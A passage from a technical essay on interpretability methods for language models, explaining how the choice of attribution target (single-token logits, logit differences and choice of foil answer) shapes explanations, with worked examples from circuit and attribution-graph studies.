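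This is good evidence that the Texas features can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute to it, because the intervention was much stronger than switching them off and also pushed the model towards California. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly large factors to change a model's output, and they suspect that the features they perturb capture only part of the mechanism.

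There may also be a route that bypasses Texas, like the shortcuts from Dallas to Austin in the Gemma graph that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe. The swap to Sacramento shows that any such shortcut was too weak to keep Austin in first place against the intervention, but it could still matter on the unmodified prompt. The 0.087 that Austin kept doesn't rule that out, since it could come from the shortcut or from Texas features that the researchers missed.

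Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by attributing the sum of the top five logits to neurons. On the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The clusters closely match the earlier categories, but they cover only 9% of the selected neurons, and the researchers already knew which categories to look for. Some of the automatic descriptions also fit loosely. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" cluster responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" cluster responds mainly to words ending in "un".

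The interventions are stronger evidence than the labels. Arora and colleagues multiplied each cluster's activations by factors between −4 and 4, and every cluster except "state" changed the top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. They then varied the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron from zero to double on 50 questions of this kind. On most of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" for a question about Dallas.

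The three studies used different models, different units and at least two different targets, but all found a step for the state and a "say a capital" step between the city and the answer. None used the difference between Austin's and Dallas's scores as the target. Their graphs explain how Austin got a high score, so citing one to explain why the model avoided Dallas goes beyond what it shows.

### Drivers that only set the kind of word

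The main danger of a single-token target is that a reader may mistake features that help many tokens equally for reasons behind the specific answer. Such features, like "a city name comes next" in the invented example, can rank near the top.

A second prompt from Ameisen and colleagues shows both kinds of feature. Their model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit. Both paths count as support for "basketball", but only the second explains the choice of sport. A shortened list that included only the "say a sport" features would omit the link between Michael Jordan and basketball.

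Grammar produces the same effect. Hanna and colleagues' annotated graph of the Dallas prompt includes a group of features labelled "preposition followed by place name", active at the last position. If the label is right, these features raise Austin's score by making a place name likely, and would raise Houston's as much. In the acronym graph, features for being inside an acronym have direct positive edges to the answer and would presumably raise the score of any other acronym too.

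You can often recognise such a feature from its label alone, but it is safer to check which other tokens its decoder vector promotes. The visualisation tools list these tokens next to each feature. If the list consists of many different sports or place names, the feature determines the kind of word.

These features still help cause the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that ablating the "sport" group changed the basketball logit much more than ablating the "Michael Jordan" group did. Without the "sport" group, the model might well have continued the sentence with something other than a sport. Subtracting the football logit would remove most of the attribution to this step, because the step also raises the football logit.

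The same goes for the "Texas" feature in the invented example, which lost most of its attribution when Dallas's logit was subtracted. An analyst who wants to know whether the model identified the state as an intermediate step should keep Austin's centred logit as the target.

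## Attributing to the difference between two tokens

A logit difference suits a question that names two answers, such as why the model chose Austin rather than Dallas. By the softmax formula, this difference is also the logarithm of the odds of the answer t against the foil f:

z_t − z_f = log(p_t / p_f)

*Distilled Circuits* (2025) defines the target this way. The two tokens are equally likely when the logit difference is zero, and the foil is more likely when it is negative. The difference between the two log-probabilities equals the logit difference, so papers that use log-probability differences have the same target.

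Contributions to the log-odds add, so their effects on the odds multiply. In the invented example, "say a capital" multiplied the odds of Austin against Dallas by about 12 and "Texas" by about 1.6, while "Dallas" divided them by about 4.5.

The logit difference doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary, the arbitrary offset, or anything else that raises both tokens' logits equally. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a difference of 1.1, and so do probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002. An analyst therefore can't tell from the difference whether the model was at all likely to produce either token.

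### What a positive contribution can mean

A source with a positive contribution to the difference need not support the answer. Each of these four sources contributes 2:

| Effect on the answer's logit | Effect on the foil's logit | Contribution to the difference | Role of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 2 | Supports the answer |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | Suppresses the foil |
| +5 | +3 | 2 | Supports both, the answer more |
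| −1 | −3 | 2 | Suppresses both, the foil more |

A list of drivers that gives only the third column makes all four look the same. Printing the two effects next to the difference solves this and takes almost no extra work, because the analyst can compute them from the same source vectors. The effects should be measured on centred logits, because the offset cancels in the difference but not in its two parts.

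### Contrastive attribution to the words of the prompt

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied Lipton's idea to language models. They took three existing ways of scoring input tokens and gave each a foil. Write q_t for the model's output for token t, such as its logit, and x_i for the embedding of input token i. The contrastive scores are

gradient norm: the sum of the absolute entries of ∇_i (q_t − q_f)

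gradient times input: x_i · ∇_i (q_t − q_f)

erasure: [q_t − q_t without i] − [q_f − q_f without i]

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to x_i, and "without i" means running the model with x_i set to zero. For gradient times input and for erasure, the contrastive score is simply the ordinary score for t minus the ordinary score for f. This is not true of the gradient norm, for which the analyst has to subtract the gradients before taking absolute values. The gradient norm also has no sign, so it can't separate words that favoured the answer from words that favoured the foil. Erasure measures a real change in the output, but it needs a new run of the model for every input token.

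Their main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods such as gradient times input usually give the most credit to the last word, "from". That word matters because it rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing", but it would support "crying" or "walking" just as well. Contrastive attribution highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

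To test this on more than one sentence, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They report selecting 12 of BLiMP's paradigms (their tables list 11), which cover five grammatical phenomena. They wrote rules to find the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, "teenagers" in this example, and checked how high each method ranked it for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

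Contrastive scores did better on average for both models. On the "teenagers" paradigm, gradient times input on GPT-2 scored 0.497 without a foil and 0.860 with one. A random ranking scored 0.741, so the method without a foil did worse than chance. For most methods, the gain from adding a foil was larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

Adding a foil can make an attribution worse when the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction. In "Craig explored that grocery store", the word "that" requires a singular noun. On a similar paradigm in which the determiner comes directly before the noun, the score for gradient times input on GPT-2 fell from 0.983 to 0.603 when Yin and Neubig added the foil. The score without the foil may overstate how well the method works, since a method that nearly always ranks the last word highest will be right whenever the last word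 is the evidence. But the contrastive method still failed to rank the determiner first in many of these sentences.

They also asked whether the explanations help people predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt, two candidate words and sometimes an explanation, and chose the word they thought GPT-2 had preferred. This produced 4,000 judgements:

| Explanation shown | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, contrastive |
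|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.00% | 65.62% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 64.62% |

The foil added about one and a half percentage points in each case. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and word pairs gave the same estimate with a p-value of 0.050, which only just counts as significant by the usual rule. When GPT-2 had chosen wrongly, participants with contrastive explanations were right only 52.25% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The task also suited contrastive explanations, because participants always chose between two given words. The largest effect was on participants' opinions. They called 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones.

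In their last experiment, Yin and Neubig grouped foils by the evidence that separates them from the answer. They used frequent words as answers, computed contrastive explanations against 10,000 foils over 500 sentences per answer, and clustered foils with similar explanations. With "he" as the answer, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one cluster. With "black" as the answer, one cluster contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "British". Nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space did not reproduce these groups, since the neighbours of "she" included pronouns of every gender. A contrastive attribution may therefore change little when the foil is replaced with one from the same cluster, but a lot when the new foil comes from a different cluster.

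### Plausible evidence and the evidence a model used

The grammar test measures whether an explanation points to the word a linguist would cite (plausibility), not whether the model actually relied on that word (faithfulness). In the simple sentence "Most associations buy those libraries", the plural verb agrees with "associations", but "Most" alone would be enough to predict the plural. An attribution that correctly showed the model relying on "Most" would fail the test. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, left out two of the subject-verb paradigms for this reason.

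Ferrando and colleagues proposed their own contrastive method, ALTI-Logit. It splits each attention layer's effect on a logit among the positions the layer reads from, then traces each share back to the prompt, accounting for how earlier layers have mixed the tokens. A token's contribution to the difference is again its contribution to the answer minus its contribution to the foil. On the grammar tests, ALTI-Logit ranked the expected words higher than Yin and Neubig's three methods did, especially when the evidence was far away.

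They also found that the expected words contributed less to the difference in sentences where the largest GPT-2 model preferred the ungrammatical word. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because it links the attribution to the model's mistakes. But part of the result is automatic, because the contributions of all the parts add up to the logit difference. That difference is negative in exactly those sentences, so some contributions had to be lower. Ferrando and colleagues recommend the method as a debugging tool to use alongside others, not as a definitive explanation.

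The contrastive function built into the Inseq library subtracts probabilities rather than logits. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* demonstrates it on an English-to-Italian translation model that produced the masculine "il" rather than the feminine "la" before "manager", and finds that the word "manager" had the most influence. The softmax affects attribution scores, although the tutorial states that it doesn't and therefore treats probabilities and logits as interchangeable.

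Suppose that the answer has a probability of 0.5 and the foil 0.1. A feature that slightly raises both logits by an amount k, and no others, changes the logit difference by zero. It changes the probability difference by

k · (p_t − p_f)(1 − p_t − p_f) = 0.16k

A feature that raises only the answer's logit by k changes the probability difference by 0.30k. The shared feature therefore gets more than half as much credit as the one that distinguishes the two words, even though the foil was meant to remove such features. A logit difference (or log-probability difference) avoids this problem.

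### The indirect-object task

The logit difference became the standard measure for tracing attention heads largely through one task. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. Their main measure was the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences with different names, places and objects, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object.

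They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced what the head sent directly to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the average difference fell. They then repeated the procedure for the heads that fed into the ones they had just found. This gave them a circuit of 26 heads with fairly simple roles. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". The "name mover" heads then copy the name they still attend to, which is "Mary". When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, 87% of the difference remained.

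Two late heads contributed strongly in the wrong direction. The logit difference alone could not show whether they were copying "John" or suppressing "Mary", so Wang and colleagues measured each head's output along the two names' unembedding vectors separately. Each head's output pointed away from the vector of whichever name the head attended to, so the heads were lowering the logit of the correct answer, "Mary". The researchers guess that this makes the model's predictions less confident and so avoids large losses when they are wrong.

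The difference still includes some effects unrelated to the task. Nanda found that a fixed bias in the final normalisation of GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, because "John" is the more common word. That is a third of the total difference of about 3 on his prompts. The bias plays no part in working out who received the drink, and it cancels only if the analyst also runs the sentence with the names swapped and averages the two results.

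Conversely, the difference leaves out how the model came to predict a person's name, much as subtracting football's logit would hide the "say a sport" step. The ablations also missed this step, because Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences in which some name was always due next. A head that signalled "a name comes next" therefore kept doing so after the replacement. Their circuit explains how GPT-2 small picks the right name but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

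The measure is still used. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the change in logit difference between the original and the altered prompt the canonical statistic for this kind of analysis.

### From attention heads to features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the same target to trace sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the model chooses between "has" and "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees" or "The girls that the teacher sees". The target is the log-probability of one verb form minus that of the other. The paper's task summary gives a difference of probabilities, but its definitions use logarithms. For each feature, they estimated how much the target would change if that feature took its value from the sentence with the other subject.

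In both Pythia and Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues found features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, features that mark the start and end of the intervening clause, and features that promote singular or plural verbs. Gemma-2-2B also has features that keep track of a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. They kept these circuits small so they could label them by hand, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Each circuit accounted for only about a fifth of its model's preference for the right verb, so important steps may be missing.

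Features that only indicate that a verb is due would again be absent, also because they have the same value whether the subject is "girl" or "girls". Marks and colleagues also traced thousands of behaviours that they had discovered automatically by clustering text, such as predicting "to" after "asked". These behaviours had no natural foil, so the researchers used a single-token target, the negative log-probability of the actual next token. One of the resulting circuits combined two mechanisms for predicting "to", one triggered by words that often precede an infinitive and the other by the object of a verb.

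### Why many researchers prefer logit differences

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the fullest argument for the logit difference, and most of it carries over from patching to attribution. Besides pointing out that the difference cancels shared causes, they argue that components add to the residual stream, so each can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but not a probability. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to Mary's logit lead over John on every prompt, but its effect on Mary's probability depends on what the other components have done. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

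A logit difference also measures partial progress. If ten heads each contribute a little to the right answer, accuracy may not change until the last head makes that answer the top prediction, and the whole improvement then appears to come from that head. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend computing several measures, which takes little compute, and say that when the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

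They also describe how the logit difference can mislead. Suppose that a model's logit for Mary is 3 higher than its logit for John on the original prompt, and 3 lower on the altered one. The researcher runs the altered prompt, copies in an activation from the original, and looks for a rise from −3 towards 3. If the copied activation breaks the model, so that its output no longer favours any word, the difference rises to about 0. The activation then appears to account for half of the mechanism, although the patch has only reduced the model's confidence in John. Checking the two names' log-probabilities separately reveals this, because such a patch lowers John's without making Mary a likely answer.

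Components that work against the answer cause another difficulty, because a circuit that leaves out all of them and some of the helpful heads can match the full model's logit difference by accident. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the two suppressing heads or the backup heads that take over when name movers fail. It matched the model's average logit difference about as well as their full circuit did, but did much worse when they removed further heads from both the circuit and the model.

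One proposed alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two whole probability distributions differ and so penalises a deviation in either direction. It is also affected by changes unrelated to the task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that this divergence, the logit difference and the probability difference can each rank a behaviourally worse circuit above a better one.

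### Probability that goes to a third token

The indirect-object task shows how much a difference between two tokens can leave out. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability must have gone to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task. The prompts and scoring may differ, but if the figures are comparable, most of the model's failures are sentences in which a third word had the highest logit, and an attribution to Mary minus John cannot explain them.

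Changes in the logit difference can also fail to reflect changes in the correct token's probability. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the subject again, the average difference barely changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, while the correct name's probability rose from 0.49 to 0.59. Almost all of that increase came from words other than the two names.

The logit difference can rise even when the answer becomes less likely. Suppose Austin has a probability of 0.60, Dallas 0.20 and a third token 0.20. A source then lowers Austin's logit by 2 and Dallas's by 4. The logit difference rises from 1.1 to 3.1, so the source appears to strongly support Austin. But Austin's probability falls to 0.29 and Dallas's to 0.01, while the third token's rises to 0.70 and it becomes the model's answer. Showing the source's effect on each city's logit separately would reveal that it lowers both. To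 see which tokens gained probability, the analyst also needs to compare the most likely tokens before and after the change.

Some recent papers add a check of this kind. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count the letters in a word, where nearly all the answers are 1, 2 or 3. It tracks the model's preference through the layers by subtracting the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers from the logit of the correct count. Because this measure leaves out all other tokens, the paper also compares the probability of the correct answer with that of the answer the model gave.

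*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) instead checks that its target tracks the behaviour it is meant to explain before tracing back from it. The behaviour is anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The target is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the answer that matches the anchor. In all four models, adding an anchor lowered this difference, and larger falls accompanied larger shifts in the models' average estimates. The researchers accept that the difference misses some effects on the rest of the distribution.

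## Choosing the alternative answer to compare with

A logit difference explains only the contrast between the answer and the chosen alternative, or foil, so a badly chosen foil can give a correct explanation of the wrong contrast. Everyday questions are little help in choosing a foil, because people usually leave it unstated. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) traces this difficulty to Lipton and illustrates it with the question of why Elizabeth opened the door, where the unstated alternative is everything else she might have done. "Why did the model say Austin?" also leaves the alternative open, so the analyst has to choose a specific foil.

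The invented example from earlier shows how much depends on this. Suppose we also know what its five features contribute to Houston and to Sacramento. Subtracting each city's contributions from Austin's gives:

| Feature | Austin minus Dallas | Austin minus Houston | Austin minus Sacramento | Austin minus the average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A city name comes next" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
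| "Texas" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.67 |
| "Say a capital" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| "Dallas" | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Raises every logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Austin's lead | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 3.17 |

"Texas" is a minor driver against Dallas and the main driver against Sacramento, while "say a capital" goes from the main driver to nothing.

### Where a foil can come from

An attractor, such as Dallas here, is the natural foil for asking why the model did or did not give a wrong answer suggested by the prompt. It misleads when the model was never close to choosing it. Gemma-2-2B gave "Dallas" a probability of at most 3.6% on this prompt, so an attribution against it explains a preference over an answer that was already unlikely. The analyst also has to guess from the prompt which answer will act as an attractor, and the guess can be wrong.

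One can avoid guessing the attractor by putting a wrong answer in the prompt. The CounterFact dataset pairs each fact with a plausible wrong answer. For example, it pairs the fact that Go Hyeon-jeong's mother tongue is Korean with the wrong answer French. *DePass* (2025) uses these pairs to build prompts that open with a false statement presented as information and then ask the question. Comparing the wrong answer's logit with and without the false statement shows how much the statement raised it. If the increase is very small, the wrong answer is a weak attractor for that model.

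The runner-up, the model's second most likely token, is always the strongest competitor to its top choice, but it may not be a wrong answer. Gemma's runner-up to "Austin" was "not", and its third choice, "the", could have begun a correct answer such as "the city of Austin". Comparing "Austin" with these tokens explains the model's phrasing rather than its choice of city. The runner-up also changes from prompt to prompt, so an average over many prompts combines different comparisons. Using the most likely token that begins a wrong answer fixes the first problem, but that token can still change from prompt to prompt.

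Another source is the correct answer to a slightly different prompt. Replacing Dallas with Oakland makes Sacramento the foil, and replacing "capital" with "largest city" makes it Houston. Comparing with this kind of foil tests which parts of the model carry the information that changed. *Beyond Patching* recommends checking that the original answer's logit minus the foil's is positive on the original prompt and negative on the changed one. If the sign does not flip, the model cannot do the task on this pair, so there is little point in tracing the mechanism there.

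Comparing the answers to two prompts cancels out whatever both prompts require. With Sacramento as the alternative, for example, the comparison hides the contribution of "say a capital", because both prompts ask for a capital. An analyst who used only that pair might conclude that the model just needs to look up the state. Changing a different word of the prompt would correct this mistake.

The choice of changed prompt probably matters more for some tasks than for others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a protein language model, while tracing how it recognises repeated sequences. The choice affected the size of the circuits more than their mechanism. But all four alterations disrupted the same repeats, whereas swapping the city and swapping "capital" remove different facts, so I would expect the mechanism to vary more between those two swaps.

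Averaging several wrong answers makes the result less dependent on any one of them, and the letter-counting study described earlier did this with the two strongest wrong counts. Averaging can also hide things. In the table, the "Dallas" feature works against Austin in one comparison and for it in another, and almost vanishes from the average. The plain average also gives Sacramento, which the model hardly considers, as much weight as Dallas. To weight the foils by how likely they are, one can use the log-odds of the answer against the whole set F of wrong answers, log(p_t / Σ_{f∈F} p_f). Its gradient with respect to the final residual stream, with the normalisation held fixed, is

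u_t − Σ_{f∈F} w_f u_f, where w_f = p_f / Σ_{g∈F} p_g

In the example, Dallas gets a weight of 0.80, Houston 0.18 and Sacramento 0.02. The contributions become 0.6 for "Texas", 2.4 for "say a capital" and −1.2 for "Dallas", close to the values from comparing with Dallas alone. The weighted average is better for explaining a particular output, while the plain average is better for finding what separates the right answer from wrong answers in general. With enough pairs, the plain average starts to resemble a concept direction.

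Reporting two or three foils separately often makes more sense. They should differ in kind, since Yin and Neubig's clusters suggest that the model relies on much the same evidence for similar foils.

A foil can also be the answer that the reader of the explanation would expect. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a system that recommends exercises and contrasts its choice with the one a layperson would probably make, as predicted by a model of human choices. This suits teaching, but for attribution it has the same weakness as a guessed attractor, because a language model may assign almost no probability to the answer people expect.

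### The sign when the model answers wrongly

Swapping the answer and the foil reverses the sign of every contribution and changes nothing else. A pruning rule based on absolute values therefore keeps the same features either way, but a rule that discards negative edges does not. In the invented example, the second rule leaves "Texas" and "say a capital" as candidates when the target is Austin minus Dallas, but only "Dallas" when the target is Dallas minus Austin.

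Sources with positive contributions to the correct-minus-wrong logit difference supported the model's answer if that answer was correct. If the model answered wrongly, these sources were outweighed, and the sources that caused the mistake have negative contributions. For example, when the model answers Dallas instead of Austin, someone who reads only the largest positive contributions will find a plausible account of why it should have answered Austin.

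For a single mistake, the easiest remedy is to put the wrong token first, so that positive contributions support the mistake. For a set of prompts that includes both right and wrong answers, a fixed order (correct minus attractor) is better for finding out what a feature does, and an order that follows the model's choice (chosen minus rejected) is better for finding out what produced its choices. For example, suppose a feature copies a city from the prompt and always adds 1.5 to the attractor's logit. In correct-minus-attractor, it contributes −1.5 on every prompt, which describes its role accurately. In chosen-minus-rejected, it contributes −1.5 where the model was right and +1.5 where it was wrong, so with equal numbers of each its average contribution is zero.

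When explaining a mistake, the foil also has to be the wrong answer the model gave. If the correct answer is Austin and the model answered Houston, the logit difference Austin minus Dallas may well be positive, and the attribution would not show that the model was wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar standard for circuits. It scores prompts that the full model gets right separately from those it gets wrong, and when the full model is wrong, it counts the circuit as agreeing only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

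### Finding a foil for real mistakes

In the examples so far, the right answer and the tempting wrong one are both obvious. Tan and colleagues (April 2026) tried contrastive attribution on failures from four standard benchmarks, where someone has to find the error in a long output and then work out what the model should have written there. The benchmarks were IFEval (following instructions such as "use no commas"), GAIA2 (long tasks that use simulated apps, averaging over 12,000 tokens of context), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (programming). The failures came from Qwen3-4B on GAIA2 and from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on the rest.

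The target was the wrong token's logit minus the correct token's. To find the wrong token, the researchers asked four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) to name the first token that made the output go wrong. At least two had to agree, which the paper calls a majority, and a person then checked the result.

On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed on the target's position to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases. Exact agreement was lower, at 74% on IFEval, 57% on EvalPlus and 56% on MATH. Moving the target by even one token changes both the text the model has read and the alternatives available to it, so the method relies heavily on the human check.

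For the correct token, they took the highest-ranked alternative among the model's ten most likely tokens that put the output back on track. If there was none, they looked at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and failing that they chose a token by hand. They required that substituting the token actually restore a correct trajectory. (An appendix words this more loosely, as a token that would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation.)

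Finally, the logit difference had to exceed 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the correct one. Tan and colleagues note that changes in numerical precision alone can shift a logit difference by about 0.5, so the threshold also helps avoid explaining differences caused by rounding error.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Failures with a usable pair | Failures excluded for lack of a correct token |
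|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Most of the remaining exclusions on EvalPlus, 43.3% of all its failures, were cases where the researchers could not identify the first error. The threshold removed 13.3% on MATH and hardly any elsewhere. The published exclusions and usable shares don't add up exactly, but it is clear enough that the hard part is finding a foil.

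### What the usable pairs showed

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to divide each difference among the context tokens. When this explained nothing, they built an attribution graph over the model's hidden states. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, token attribution alone suggested a cause in most cases. They sorted the explained cases into two patterns, which can occur together.

The more common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on a relevant token. For example, Qwen3-0.6B was told to write a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, but it wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in Qwen3-4B, but it did not in Qwen3-0.6B.

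In the other pattern, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. In a programming task, it had to write a loop between two numbers that could be given in either order. It wrote "(a" where "(min" was needed, and the attribution traced much of this error to an earlier "(a" in the function's definition. The earlier token was in effect an attractor, though few people would have picked it out in advance.

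Assigning these patterns requires judging how much weight a token should have had, and people disagree about that. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators chose the same pattern in 39% of the IFEval cases, 40% of the MATH cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases. I trust the individual examples more than the proportions.

The claim that the highlighted tokens mattered has firmer support. In each of 60 failures, masking the highest-ranked tokens (1.7 on average) changed the model's top prediction, so the wrong prediction depended on them. But the new prediction could be any other token, so this doesn't show that the masked tokens favoured the wrong token over the correct one in particular.

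Many MATH failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and ranked "0" above "1" as the next digit. Comparing "0" with "1" is the right contrast, but the explanation lies in how the model estimates a power, which doesn't correspond to any word in the prompt. Tan and colleagues think explaining such cases would require tracing individual neurons, because their graphs treat each hidden state as a single node.

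They also tested whether the choice of correct token mattered. For 12 failures, they built three further pairs with other plausible correct tokens, and on average 7.51 of the ten tokens that most supported the mistake stayed the same. This supports the general picture more than it supports any single token on the list, since about a quarter of the tokens changed. Some overlap is expected because every pair for a failure contains the same wrong token. The test covered only context tokens, and internal features might be less stable.

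### The cost of keeping only clean pairs

A pair is usable only if the mistake begins at one identifiable token, replacing that token alone fixes it, and the model scores the wrong token above its replacement by a clear margin. Each requirement makes the attribution easier to interpret but the sample less representative. On three of the four benchmarks, about 80% of failures did not meet all three requirements.

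The requirement that one token restore a correct trajectory probably matters most. A model that recovers after one substitution was able to do the rest of the task, so its mistake is likely to be local, such as an overlooked instruction. A model that cannot do the task gives no usable pair. We should therefore expect overlooked instructions to be common among the remaining pairs, and we can't infer from this how common they are among failures in general. Tan and colleagues accept that errors that build up over several steps need contrasts between phrases or steps.

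Selection also affects Tan and colleagues' comparison of models. They collected IFEval pairs on which Qwen3-0.6B preferred the wrong token by more than 1, then ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the same pairs. The larger models mostly preferred the correct token, and the instructions now counted against the wrong one. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine improvement, but a model of the same ability as Qwen3-0.6B that made different mistakes would also look better on these pairs. Their study of Olmo-3-7B-Think during training has the same problem, because it followed cases that an early checkpoint had got wrong. A fairer test would add cases that the larger or later model gets wrong and the smaller or earlier one gets right.

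Circuit studies often use only prompts that the model answers correctly, which introduces the opposite bias. They show how the model reaches the right answer but may miss what causes its errors. In either case, the analyst should report how many prompts each filter removed.

### Option letters and an irrelevant number

A multiple-choice format makes foils easy to find, because the wrong answers are listed and each has a one-token label. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, June 2026) uses this format to study how an irrelevant number affects a model's estimate. It uses 100 numerical questions, each with nine options that include the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. For example, a question whose answer is 27 days has anchors of 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine, placed before the question, mentions one of the anchors. The control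 prompt replaces that number with a string of X's of the same token length.

The target was

m = logit(letter of the correct option) − logit(letter of the anchor's option)

so a lower m means that the anchor has become more competitive. This is a planted attractor with a matched control, which is about as good as the choice of a foil gets.

The check against behaviour was positive but uneven. The average fall in m ranged from 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B with low anchors to 7.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with high anchors. Across questions, the rank correlation between the fall in m and the shift of the model's average estimate towards the anchor was 0.73 and 0.75 for the two base models with high anchors, but only 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For that model, a circuit that explains m may explain little about which questions show strong anchoring.

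They then ranked parts of the models by attribution patching. Node-level methods score whole attention heads and MLPs, while edge-level methods score the separate connections between them. To test a ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked parts at their control values, replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the gap in m remained. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and averaged over size, so that 1 is a perfect score:

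| Method | Range over four models and both anchors |
|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.36–0.67 |
| Nodes, with averaged gradients | 0.60–0.71 |
| Edges | 0.84–0.96 |
| Edges, with averaged gradients | 0.92–0.97 |
| Random edges | 0.25–0.33 |

"Averaged gradients" here are gradients averaged over several points between the two inputs. The advantage of edges is large and holds for the 7B Qwen and 8B Llama models, with and without instruction tuning. Some of it arises because edges are finer units, so a small set of them can keep one useful connection of a head and drop the rest. The scores also use m, so they measure only how well a circuit accounts for the model's choice between two letters.

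Changing the prompt and switching the foil from the low anchor's option to the high anchor's changed the circuits only partly, with 66% to 71% of the top 5% of edges staying the same. Averaged over all sizes, each circuit worked nearly as well on the other anchor, with scores of 0.93 to 0.98. Small circuits transferred less reliably. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the low-anchor circuit with 5% of the edges recovered only 46% of the high-anchor gap.

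When the answers are option letters, the target vector is the difference between the unembedding vectors of, say, "C" and "F", so the attribution includes any general bias towards "C". The anchoring study therefore placed the options in four rotated orders for attribution and 20 random orders for its behavioural measures. Anchoring also depended on the number of options. With nine options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions. With two options it did so on only 2%, so a two-option version would have provided an equally clear alternative answer but almost no anchoring to explain.

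A forced one-token answer can also differ from what the model would write freely. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose between candidates and named a fact that a rejected candidate lacked. In one example, adding that fact to the candidate's profile changed the model's written choice, but the forced probability of the candidate's label rose only from 0.055 to 0.079. An attribution to the label would have missed most of the change. An analyst interested in free text should first check that the label and the written answer agree.

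### Answers that span several tokens

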